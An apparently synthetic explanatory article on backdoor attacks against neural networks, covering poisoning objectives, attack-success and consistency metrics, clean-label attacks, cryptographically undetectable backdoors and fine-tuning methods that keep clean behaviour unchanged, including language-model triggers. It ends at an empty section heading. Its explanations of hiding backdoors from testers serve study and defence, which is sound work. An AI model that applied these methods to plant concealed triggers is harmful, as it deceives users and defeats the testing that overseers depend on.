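# Preserving clean accuracy in backdoored neural networks, and what backdoor learning depends on

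## What a backdoor is and how one is learned

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned rule that makes the network give a chosen output whenever its input carries a particular feature, and behave normally the rest of the time. This feature, called the trigger, might be a patch of pixels in the corner of an image or a name in a prompt. Researchers have studied backdoors since 2017, at first mostly in image classifiers and later in large language models too. For language models, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback among the stages at which a backdoor can enter. Backdoors are a practical worry because many people use networks they did not train, and many train networks without having written or checked all of the data.

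### Classifiers, logits and loss

A neural network classifier assigns an input $x$, such as a photograph, to one of $C$ classes. It passes the input through a sequence of layers, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix, adds constants and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The matrix entries and constants are the network's weights, written together as $\theta$. Once the architecture has fixed how the layers are arranged, the weights determine what the network computes.

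The last layer produces one score per class. These scores are the logits, $s_1, \dots, s_C$, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "bird". Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier predicts "cat". Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, so two networks can produce identical probabilities from different logits.

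Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss, $L$. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability on the labelled class. For the photograph above the loss is 0.41 if the label is "cat" and 2.41 if it is "bird". Training is then a search for weights that make the total loss over the training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ small:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

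Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output on $x$. In practice, training takes many small steps, each shifting the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on a random batch of examples. Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from the weights of an already trained model, usually with far less data.

The formula does not account for why an example has its label. Backdoors depend on this, because any feature of the input that helps predict the labels can lower the loss, even one a person would consider irrelevant.

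### The standard objective, and BadNets

Write $T(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $t$ for the target label, the output that the trigger is meant to produce. A clean example is an ordinary pair $(x, y)$. A poisoned example, in the simplest case, is a pair $(T(x), t)$. In their survey of the field, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the training objective on the mixed data as a sum of two parts:

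$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{clean}}} L(f_\theta(x), y) \; + \sum_{(T(x),t) \in D_{\text{poison}}} L(f_\theta(T(x)), t)$$

A network learns a backdoor through the ordinary training objective, whose terms can be grouped into those for clean examples and those for poisoned ones. Suppose the training set contains two copies of a cat photograph, one unchanged and labelled "cat", the other with a white patch added and labelled "bird". Classifying cats as birds in general would lower the loss on the second copy but raise it on the first. Only the patch distinguishes the two copies, so the network can lower both losses if the patch raises the "bird" logit enough.

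Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed in *BadNets* (2017) that this works. They used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals; another was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They added the trigger to copies of a random share of the training images, changed the copies' labels and retrained the network. They tested the single pixel with all 90 pairings of a true digit and a wrong target digit. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and fell slightly in some runs. The network failed to give the target label on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

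It was not obvious beforehand that one network could both classify images and detect a trigger. Gu and colleagues describe an easier design, in which one network classifies, a second detects the trigger and a final layer merges their outputs. But a customer who orders a trained network normally specifies its architecture, so the trigger detector has to share the classifier's weights. Gu and colleagues trained single networks that did both. In one, the trigger made the network label every digit as the next one up, and they found first-layer filters that appeared only to recognise the trigger.

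A second experiment used American traffic signs and a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. The researchers then stuck a real yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

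The same objective applies to language models, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes it as training on the union of a clean and a poisoned dataset. The label becomes a whole response, the loss depends on the probability the model gives to that response, and "target behaviour" is a more natural term than "target label". Khilar (2026) gives a small example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. A model learns to answer that the capital of Peru is Lima even when the user suggests Quito. In some training examples, a short phrase precedes the question and the response agrees with the user instead. After training, the phrase switches the model from correcting users to agreeing with them.

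### Four numbers, on an invented dataset

A training set might contain 1,000 photographs of cats, dogs and birds. Of these, 950 are clean, and the other 50 show cats and dogs but have a white patch added to the image and the label "bird".

The poison count is 50, and the poison fraction is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Papers differ on how to calculate the fraction. In *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) divide by the number of clean examples instead, which here gives 50/950, or 5.3%. The difference is small here, but when half the dataset is poisoned, the poison fraction is 50% and their ratio is 100%.

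The other two numbers come from testing the trained network on new images, say 100 of each animal. Without the patch, it classifies 282 of the 300 images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. If the same network trained without the poison classifies 285 correctly, the backdoor has lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point. If the network labels 176 of the 200 cats and dogs "bird" when the patch is added, the attack success rate, or ASR, is 88%.

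The birds sit out the second test for a good reason. A harmless classifier that ignored the patch and got every photograph right would answer "bird" on all 100 of them, and so score 33% on the full 300 without having any backdoor. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, accordingly define the rate as a conditional probability, over test inputs whose true label is something other than the target:

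$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f_\theta(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right]$$

(Here $f_\theta$ stands for the predicted class.)

Making a backdoor more reliable can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. In the MNIST experiments of Gu and colleagues, training on a larger share of triggered images lowered the error on triggered inputs but raised it on clean ones.

How the objective weighs the clean and poisoned piles also matters. Guo and colleagues use the sum of the losses over each pile, while Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, use the mean. In the invented dataset, using the mean makes each poisoned photograph count 19 times as much as a clean one. Someone who trains on the mixture without knowing which examples are poisoned minimises the version with sums, in which every example counts the same.

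Research on language models uses the same names for these measures but defines them slightly differently. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Their "clean accuracy" is the share of untriggered outputs in which the model does not switch. A high score means that the backdoor stays inactive without the trigger, not that the model's answers are correct. They also tested inputs with a similar but different trigger, since a backdoor that responds to similar triggers is easier to discover by accident. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), one of the field's first papers, already included a success rate for the "wrong key", which should be zero.

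### Who controls the loss

Results on backdoors come from two rather different situations, and a finding from one need not hold in the other.

Sometimes a person contributes data to a model that someone else trains. Souly and colleagues assume that this person can alter a fixed number of examples in the web text used for pretraining or in the data that outside contractors supply for fine-tuning. The trainer still chooses the architecture, the loss and the number of steps. The contributor may not know what else is in the training set. Li and colleagues study the case where the trainer pools several sources and the contributor can access only part of the data.

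In the other situation, a person takes a finished, clean model and fine-tunes it alone. Zhang and colleagues study this setting and point out that training a large backdoored model from scratch takes a large dataset, so starting from a model that already works is attractive. The person fine-tuning the model chooses the loss as well as the data, and so can add a term that penalises any change in the model's behaviour on clean inputs. A data contributor cannot change the loss and can only hope that the ordinary one preserves that behaviour.

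The two differ in whether the attacker controls the loss. Fine-tuning does not distinguish them, since contributed data can end up in a fine-tuning run as easily as in pretraining. *BadNets* falls somewhere in between. Its attacker is a hired trainer who may change anything, but its digit experiments changed only the training data, apart from some adjustments to the step size and batch size when training failed to converge.

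### Wrong labels and right ones

An image of a cat labelled "bird" is easy to notice. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, including 100 poisoned ones, by how badly each label fitted its image. They found about 20 of the poisoned images among the 300 worst fits, and many of those 20 were plainly mislabelled.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to inputs that already belong to the target class, and the labels stay correct. In the invented dataset, this would mean 50 birds with white patches, labelled "bird". Attackers can use only this kind of poisoning when somebody else does the labelling. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of malware files, which anyone can submit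 but antivirus tools label.

When Tsipras and colleagues restricted the *BadNets* method to correctly labelled images, only one class exceeded 50% attack success, even at 25% poisoning. They attribute this to the images being easy to classify without the patch. The network can recognise a bird from its feathers and beak, so the loss on that image is already low and learning the patch would reduce it little. The attack worked when they altered the poisoned images to make them harder to classify but still plausible to a human. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, and *NT-ML* (2025) reports that they succeed less often than attacks with changed labels.

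In the failed version, every poisoned example paired the trigger with the target label, but this was not enough for the network to learn the connection.

Some language-model experiments fit neither description. In one from *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the target behaviour is answering in German. Each poisoned example pairs a prompt containing the name Michael with a list of numbers written by a model instructed to speak only German. The lists contain no German, so an inspector would find no wrong label.

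### What a user would notice

Gu and colleagues imagine a customer who sends a network out for training, gets the weights back and accepts the network if its accuracy on a private set of held-out examples reaches an agreed threshold. The held-out examples carry no trigger, so the test measures only clean accuracy, and a network that passes could still be wrong on every triggered input.

Other kinds of poisoning are easier to detect. Vassilev and colleagues observe that standard performance metrics usually reveal poisoning meant to degrade a model's overall performance. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares this kind of poisoning with backdoor poisoning, and found that flipping labels visibly damaged ordinary performance. Backdoor poisoning changed clean accuracy on MNIST by no more than 1.15 percentage points for any classifier at any poison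 fraction, and attack success was never below 96% on either of the study's two datasets. The largest loss of clean accuracy from a backdoor was 3.3 points, for a simple linear classifier on images of clothing with 20% of the data poisoned.

A small change in average accuracy can still hide larger changes in individual classes. In the traffic-sign experiment, overall clean accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% while accuracy on warning signs rose from 91.0% to 93.3%. Someone with the original network could have seen that the new one was answering differently, but not by checking the average alone.

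This leads to the first of two questions, which is how someone can fine-tune a backdoor into a working model without changing its answers to ordinary inputs, either individually or on average. The second question is what a network learns a backdoor from. It may learn mainly from seeing the trigger paired with the target label often enough, or the result may depend on what else is in the training data. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples largely determines whether a model learns the backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean data, whereas Clarke and colleagues found poisoned examples that had little effect by themselves but produced a backdoor when clean examples were added.

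## What it means to leave clean behaviour unchanged

A backdoored model should behave like the original on clean inputs. Researchers have defined this requirement precisely in several ways, from equal average accuracy to a guarantee borrowed from cryptography.

### Equal accuracy

The weakest version requires only that the two models have about the same clean accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues call global consistency. For tasks with many classes, they also report top-5 accuracy, the share of inputs whose correct class is among the model's five highest-scoring ones. Language models can be compared on standard benchmarks instead. Souly and colleagues compared one of their poisoned models with the original on eight benchmarks, and no score differed by more than one percentage point. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, still gives attack success rate and clean accuracy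 as the typical measures.

Two models can have the same accuracy and still differ on many inputs. Suppose each classifies 90 of 100 inputs correctly, and they have $k$ errors in common. Then one model is right and the other wrong on $20 - 2k$ inputs. This number is 0 if they fail on the same ten inputs and 20 if their errors don't overlap. If their errors were independent, they would share about one, so exactly one model would be right on about 18 inputs.

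Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Surgery*, first raised this as a problem for backdoors. They proposed measuring it by the correlation between the two models' results on individual inputs. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the original model is right on input $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c_i^*$ be the same for the backdoored model. With bars for averages, the score is

$$C = \frac{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})(c_i^* - \bar{c}^*)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i^* - \bar{c}^*)^2}}$$

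In the example with 90 correct answers out of 100, this equals $(k-1)/9$, which is 1 for ten shared errors, 0 for one, and about −0.11 for none.

One of their experiments used a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. They fine-tuned it on poisoned data so that a rare word made it label negative reviews positive. The trigger worked every time, and clean accuracy fell only from 93.59% to 93.26%, but the correlation between correctness on each review before and after fine-tuning was 0.697. Given those accuracies, this means that about 3.7% of reviews were labelled differently. Roughly 2.0% became wrong and 1.7% became right, so average accuracy fell only by the difference.

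*Neural Network Surgery* treats backdoors as one case of a wider problem: how to change one of a trained model's responses without changing the others. In another case, the researchers taught a dialogue system to answer a *Star Wars* greeting. Replies in a conversation are not simply right or wrong, so they scored each one by its overlap with a reference reply and correlated the scores from before and after the change. Human raters found the replies about as relevant after ordinary fine-tuning as before (3.05 against 3.11), but the correlation was only 0.157.

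In *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, Zhang and colleagues trained a backdoored image classifier from random weights. Its clean accuracy was 94.74%, against 94.72% for the original model, but the correlation between the two models' correctness on each image was only 0.547, which implies that about 4.5% of images changed between right and wrong. The backdoor need not have caused all of these changes, because two clean networks trained from different random weights also make somewhat different errors. When they ran the same ordinary training from the clean model's weights, the correlation was higher, at 0.739.

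### Agreement on each input

A model can also change without changing which answers are right. It may become less confident, or replace one wrong answer with another. Zhang and colleagues therefore add four measures to the correlation. They call the property that all five measure "instance-wise consistency". Each of the four compares the models' outputs on individual clean inputs and averages the results.

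The earlier photograph has logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "bird". Fine-tuning could raise the "dog" logit to 1.8, or it could add 5 to every logit. In the formulas, $s_i$ and $p_i$ are the original model's logits and probabilities, and a star marks those of the backdoored model.

| Measure | Calculation for one input | "Dog" logit rises to 1.8 | Every logit rises by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
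| Probability distance | $\sum_i (p_i^* - p_i)^2$ | 0.054 | 0 |
| Logit distance | $\sum_i (s_i^* - s_i)^2$ | 0.64 | 75 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | $\sum_i p_i \ln (p_i / p_i^*)$ | 0.067 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln (p_i / m_i) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i^* \ln (p_i^* / m_i)$, where $m_i = (p_i + p_i^*)/2$ | 0.017 | 0 |

The model still answers "cat" in both cases, so the correlation would not detect any change. But in the first case the probability of "cat" has dropped from 0.67 to 0.51, which all four measures detect. In the second case only the logit distance detects a change.

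KL divergence grows large when the original model gives a class high probability and the new model gives it almost none. It is not symmetric, so swapping the two models changes the result. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with the average of the two, which makes it symmetric and keeps it below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Zhang and colleagues report Jensen–Shannon values as high as 1.6, which exceeds this limit, and their printed formula contains the same KL term twice. They probably averaged the KL divergence in the two directions, which has no upper limit.

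If the logit distance is zero on every test input, the other four measures are perfect too. Otherwise, the measures can rank methods differently. In Zhang and colleagues' film-review experiments, the method with the smallest logit distance did not have the smallest KL divergence.

*Neural Network Surgery* prefers the correlation because distances have different scales on different tasks, which makes them hard to compare. But the correlation can be misleadingly low when errors are rare. If two models are each right on 99 of 100 inputs and make different errors, their correlation is about −0.01, although they differ in correctness on only two inputs. A low score is therefore hard to interpret without the models' accuracies.

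### Agreement on which inputs?

All of these measures are averages over a set of clean inputs, normally test data from the model's own task, and the choice of set can change the result a great deal. Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023) give an example in *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*. They examined TrojanNet, which leaves a classifier's weights alone and attaches a small separate network that is meant to output zeros until the input contains the trigger.

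For each input, they treated the logits of the clean model and of the backdoored model as two vectors and computed the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(x) = \frac{f^*(x) \cdot f(x)}{\lVert f^*(x) \rVert \, \lVert f(x) \rVert}$$

Here $f(x)$ and $f^*(x)$ are the two vectors of logits. A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction, though they can differ in length. Doubling every logit in one of them leaves the value unchanged but makes that classifier more confident. In the cat example, it raises the probability of "cat" from 0.67 to 0.87.

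The classifier labelled images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of objects and animals. Attaching TrojanNet lowered its clean accuracy by 0.47 percentage points. The average similarity was 0.9717 on ImageNet images but 0.6552 on photographs of celebrities' faces without any trigger. Lv and colleagues explain that the attached network misclassified the faces as triggered inputs and so produced non-zero outputs for them, but did this for few ImageNet images.

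Lv and colleagues, who made this comparison, had a rival method to promote, and it scored above 0.98 on both sets. A gap this large is not typical of backdoors. They also tested two other earlier methods, on other networks, and for each, the similarities on the two kinds of image were within 0.03 of each other.

Measuring clean accuracy could not have revealed TrojanNet's problem with faces, because an ImageNet classifier has no correct answer for a portrait. Agreement between two models doesn't depend on correct answers, so anyone who has both models can measure it on any inputs.

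An ordinary test can also miss faults on inputs that resemble the trigger. *Neural Network Surgery* gives the example of a dialogue system fine-tuned to reply "happy new year" to "happy new year". It might then give the same reply to "I am happy". The fault would barely change the score on a test set with few such sentences, but users would find it annoying.

Souly and colleagues measured this fault by testing models on inputs with triggers similar to the real one. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of these inputs on which the model does not show the target behaviour. If the backdoored cat, dog and bird classifier also labels 30 of 200 cats and dogs "bird" when the patch is grey instead of white, its near-trigger accuracy is 85%. This score can fall when clean accuracy does not, as it did in some of their pretraining experiments. It also depends on which near-triggers the tester chooses,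 and a tester who does not know the trigger cannot choose any.

### No input that a tester can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) set a much stronger requirement, that no feasible test could reveal the backdoor, whatever inputs the tester chose. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns the classifier but secretly keeps a key that lets it change the decision on any application by altering a few details. The alteration can depend on the rest of the input, so the trigger is not a fixed patch or word.

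A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifiers it produces from honestly trained ones. The strictness of this requirement depends on what information the algorithm has. If it has only averages over the data, such as the expected loss, the requirement is close to equal clean accuracy. Black-box undetectability must hold even when the algorithm can query the classifier on any inputs. For white-box undetectability, the algorithm also has access to the whole network, including its weights.

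In the black-box case, let $h_n$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde{h}_n$ a backdoored one. A testing algorithm $A$ queries one of them and outputs 1 or 0 as its verdict. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such $A$ that runs in polynomial time,

$$\left| \Pr[A^{h_n} = 1] - \Pr[A^{\tilde{h}_n} = 1] \right| \le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

The number $n$ sets the level of security, much as key length does. As $n$ grows, the right-hand side shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of $n$. The algorithm therefore outputs "backdoored" almost exactly as often for honest classifiers as for backdoored ones.

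Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any training procedure admits a backdoor of this kind if one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography assumes that they exist. They are enough to build digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key sign a message and anyone with the matching public key check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly forge a valid signature, even after seeing many genuine ones.

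The backdoored classifier treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it:

$$\tilde{h}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the chosen output} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The two classifiers can differ only on an input that contains a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the secret key would have forged a signature, which by assumption no efficient algorithm can do. So both classifiers give the same answer to every query the tester can feasibly make.

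A simpler design in the same paper shows why the signature is needed. It replaces the signature with a secret checksum, which any given input passes with probability $2^{-n}$. The two classifiers agree on almost every input, but anyone who reads the network can work out the checksum and construct inputs on which the classifiers differ. With signatures, reading the network does not help anyone construct such inputs, because the public key it reveals is enough to check a signature but not to make one.

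This guarantee covers the cases that cause problems for the weaker measures. If the two classifiers had noticeably different clean accuracy, a tester could find an input on which they disagree by sampling ordinary inputs, and the guarantee rules this out. Unrelated images and altered signatures don't help the tester find one either. The two classifiers are still different functions, and any input can be turned into one on which they disagree by changing a limited number of its entries. The guarantee only limits what a tester can find in a reasonable time, and it depends on an assumption about computation that no experiment on the model could confirm.

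It also leaves open whether someone who reads the weights would notice that the network contains a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve white-box undetectability only for much narrower kinds of model, with a single hidden layer of randomly drawn weights. The attacker tampers only with the random draw, and the proof for one of these models assumes that certain lattice problems (geometric problems about grids of points) are hard. In that construction, a single pair of original and triggered inputs reveals the attacker's key. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor could be undetectable to someone reading the weights and also prevent someone who sees such pairs from using it. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) examines whether the construction needs specialised cryptographic software or only ordinary numerical libraries.

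None of these constructions uses poisoned examples to teach a network its trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether training on such examples could give an attacker a similar advantage, by teaching the network a rule for recognising triggers that a defender could not feasibly work out from examples of triggered and untriggered inputs.

Kaneko proves that it could not, as long as information about the rule enters training only through the labels. Suppose that training on $m$ labelled examples produces a working backdoor, which fires on nearly all triggered inputs and almost no others. The trained model can then be used to classify inputs as triggered or untriggered, so the training procedure has learned the rule from $m$ examples. A defender with the same number of examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. Therefore, if no efficient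 procedure can learn the rule, poisoned labels cannot install it. The result holds even if the attacker runs the training or hides a secret key in the weights.

Kaneko also tested the argument on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, attack success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rule rose together. When recovering the rule required solving a problem cryptographers believe is hard, both stayed at chance.

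The proof assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggered inputs, which Kaneko acknowledges may be hard to obtain. It also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor.

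## Why a small change of weights is enough

Fine-tuning a backdoor into a trained network changes its weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the weight perturbation. A network's outputs change continuously with its weights, so a small enough perturbation barely changes any output. But a backdoor must greatly change the outputs on triggered inputs, so it is not obvious that a small perturbation can produce one.

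### Keeping every weight near its original value

Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) showed in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* that small changes to a trained network's weights can inject a backdoor. They took the idea from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier err. They trained the network to give the target label on triggered inputs and to match the original model's predictions on clean ones. After each training step, they moved any weight that was more than a fixed distance $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the edge of that range.

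One of their networks had 20 layers and sorted the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes. The trigger was a small blank square in the lower right corner, and the target label was "dog". The original network had a clean accuracy of 91.48%.

| Limit $\epsilon$ on each weight | Length of $\delta$, as a share of the length of $\theta$ | Clean accuracy | Triggered images labelled "dog" |
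|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1.8% | 86.82% | 18.11% |
| 0.005 | 4.2% | 87.27% | 90.62% |
| 0.01 | 6.9% | 89.76% | 99.78% |
| 0.02 | 8.7% | 90.03% | 99.95% |
| None | 9.1% | 90.21% | 99.98% |

A vector's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The test images included real dogs, so a network without a backdoor would score about 10% in the last column.

A limit of 0.005 on the weight change was enough for a fairly reliable backdoor, but the tightest limits gave the lowest clean accuracy. Garg and colleagues saw a similar drop in some text classifiers and suggested that when weights can change only slightly, training favours the backdoor over the original task. At the tightest limit, 0.002, attack success was higher in deeper networks, rising from 37% with 32 layers to 75% with 56.

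They also backdoored six text classifiers, using the word "trigger" as the trigger. With a limit of 0.01, attack success ranged from 92% to 100%, and clean accuracy changed by −4.2 to +0.5 percentage points.

### Fine-tuning stays close without a limit

Even with no limit, the weights in the table moved by only 9% of their length. Zhang and colleagues report in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* that the weights usually move little when backdoor training starts from a clean model. For a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10, the length of $\delta$ was 1.5 when they fine-tuned the clean model on 640 images and 2.1 when they used the full training set. A backdoored network trained from random weights ended up 44.1 away from the clean one. All three backdoored networks had attack success above 97% and clean accuracy within about 1.2 points of the clean model's.

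The starting point doesn't account for all of this difference. Training from random weights also began with steps 100 times larger than in fine-tuning, and took about four times as many steps as fine-tuning on the full set. A large distance doesn't necessarily mean different behaviour, since reordering a network's hidden units moves its weights a long way without changing any output.

Still, 1.5 to 2.1 is a short distance for a change that redirects nearly every triggered image. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a backdoored solution exists close to the clean weights, and that training tends to find it and stay there.

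### How far the weights have to move

Let $L$ be the average loss on the clean examples, $L^*$ the average loss on the poisoned ones, and $\eta$ the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. Up to a constant factor, training on the mixture minimises $L + \eta L^*$.

The derivation assumes that the original weights $\theta$ are at a minimum of the clean loss. The gradient, the vector of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight, is therefore zero: $\nabla L(\theta) = 0$. At the new minimum, the clean and poison gradients have to cancel:

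$$\nabla L(\theta + \delta) + \eta \nabla L^*(\theta + \delta) = 0$$

If $\delta$ is small, two approximations simplify this equation. The clean gradient starts at zero and grows in proportion to the curvature of the loss, so $\nabla L(\theta + \delta) \approx H\delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The poison gradient hardly changes over a short distance, so its value at the original weights, $g^* = \nabla L^*(\theta)$, can replace it. This gives $H\delta + \eta g^* \approx 0$, or

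$$\delta \approx -\eta H^{-1} g^*$$

The same approximations give the effect on each loss:

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^T H \delta = \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{*T} H^{-1} g^*, \qquad \Delta L^* \approx \delta^T g^* = -\eta\, g^{*T} H^{-1} g^*$$

The clean loss rises by $\eta/2$ times the amount the poison loss falls. With one poisoned example per hundred clean ones, $\eta = 0.01$, so the rise is 1/200 of the fall. This is because the clean loss starts at a minimum, where a small step in any direction barely raises it, while the poison loss has a nonzero slope there, so a small step can lower it immediately.

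Take a model with only two weights, with $H = \text{diag}(10, 0.1)$, $g^* = (1, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.01$. The poison gradient is equally strong for both weights, but the clean loss curves 100 times more sharply along the first. The formula gives

$$\delta \approx -0.01 \times (0.1,\ 10) = (-0.001,\ -0.1)$$

The clean loss rises by about 0.0005 and the poison loss falls by about 0.1. Almost all of that fall comes from changing the second weight, which can move far before the clean loss rises much. Zhang and colleagues argue that some triggers, such as marks in an image corner that is normally blank, mostly affect flat directions like this one.

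### Where the approximation fails

A fall of 0.1 in the poison loss is too small to create a backdoor. If the original model gives the target label a probability of 1% on a triggered input, the loss there is 4.6, and it has to fall nearly to zero. In the two-weight example, a fall of 4.6 would need $\eta \approx 0.46$. The second weight would then move by about 4.6 and, according to the formula, the clean loss would rise by about 1, which is far from negligible.

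We can't expect $H$ or $g^*$ to stay constant over such a distance. The poison gradient shrinks as the network learns the backdoor, so the formula will usually overstate how far the weights move. Zhang and colleagues used a poisoning ratio of 50%, which is well outside the range where the formula is accurate. The distances they measured show that the perturbation was short, but are not a test of the formula.

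The inverse of $H$ may not exist either. Large networks usually have directions in which the clean loss does not curve, and there the formula would divide by zero. These directions are the most useful to an attacker, because moving along them does not raise the clean loss, at least locally.

The formula also doesn't show whether training will reach the nearby minimum it describes. To argue that it will, Zhang and colleagues rely on two earlier results about stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. First, the number of steps needed to reach a solution grows exponentially with its distance, so training should find a nearby solution long before a distant one. Second, the time needed to leave the region around a minimum grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier. They expect this barrier to be high around a successful backdoor but did not measure it, so this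 part of their explanation is plausible but not proved.

### Penalising changes to the weights

If small perturbations tend to preserve clean behaviour, an attacker might try to make them even smaller. An L2 penalty does this by adding $\lambda \sum_i \delta_i^2$ to the training loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the two-weight example, the shortest perturbation that lowers the poison loss by the same 0.1 changes both weights equally, by about −0.05. Its length is 0.07 instead of 0.10, but it raises the clean loss by 0.013, about 25 times as much as before. This is because it moves the first weight 50 times further, in the direction where the clean loss is steep.

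Elastic weight consolidation, which was developed to teach a network new tasks without erasing old ones, addresses this by penalizing changes to some weights more than others. The penalty is $\lambda \sum_i F_i \delta_i^2$, where $F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$, a measure of how strongly the model's predictions depend on that weight. Since $F_i$ approximates the curvature $H_{ii}$, the penalty approximates the rise in clean loss, but it ignores interactions between weights.

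A third option is to change only a few weights, by however much is needed. *Neural Network Surgery*, the paper that first compared backdoored and original models input by input, proposes this to limit side effects. One version uses the penalty $\lambda \sum_i |\delta_i|$ on the weight changes $\delta_i$, which tends to leave most weights exactly as they were. On CIFAR-10, the method changed between one weight in ten million and one in 100,000. It changed about one in 10,000 for text classifiers and a quarter of all weights for the dialogue systems.

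In the logit anchoring paper, Zhang and colleagues compared the three penalties with ordinary fine-tuning. These are their results on CIFAR-10 with 640 training images, where the original model's clean accuracy was 94.72%:

| Method | Length of $\delta$ | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Correlation with original model's correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.510 | 97.63% | 93.58% | 0.697 |
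| L2 penalty | 0.879 | 93.48% | 93.68% | 0.729 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1.420 | 95.20% | 93.81% | 0.739 |
| Neural network surgery | 1.449 | 97.67% | 93.89% | 0.752 |

The L2 penalty cut the distance by 42%, but it raised clean accuracy by only 0.1 points and lowered attack success by four points. None of the accuracy gains is convincing, because ordinary fine-tuning averaged 93.88% clean accuracy over five runs, about the same as the best result in the table.

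The test of elastic weight consolidation may also be misleading. The printed formula divides each $F_i$ by the sum over all weights, multiplies the result by 0.9 and adds 0.1. With millions of weights, almost every $F_i$ is a tiny fraction of the sum, so the formula gives almost every weight a value close to 0.1. If the experiments followed this formula, they tested something very close to a weak L2 penalty.

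Results on other datasets were mixed. On film reviews, with only 64 training examples, ordinary fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy from 93.59% to 78.91%, while surgery lowered it only to 83.64%. On a harder image task with 200 classes, none of the three penalties improved clean accuracy.

With the full CIFAR-10 training set, the L2 penalty roughly halved the length of $\delta$, from 2.109 to 1.096, but the average logit distance from the original model rose from 0.998 to 1.138. Keeping the weights closer to the original model's therefore did not keep the outputs closer. A penalty can instead target the difference in outputs directly.

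### Changing one word's vector

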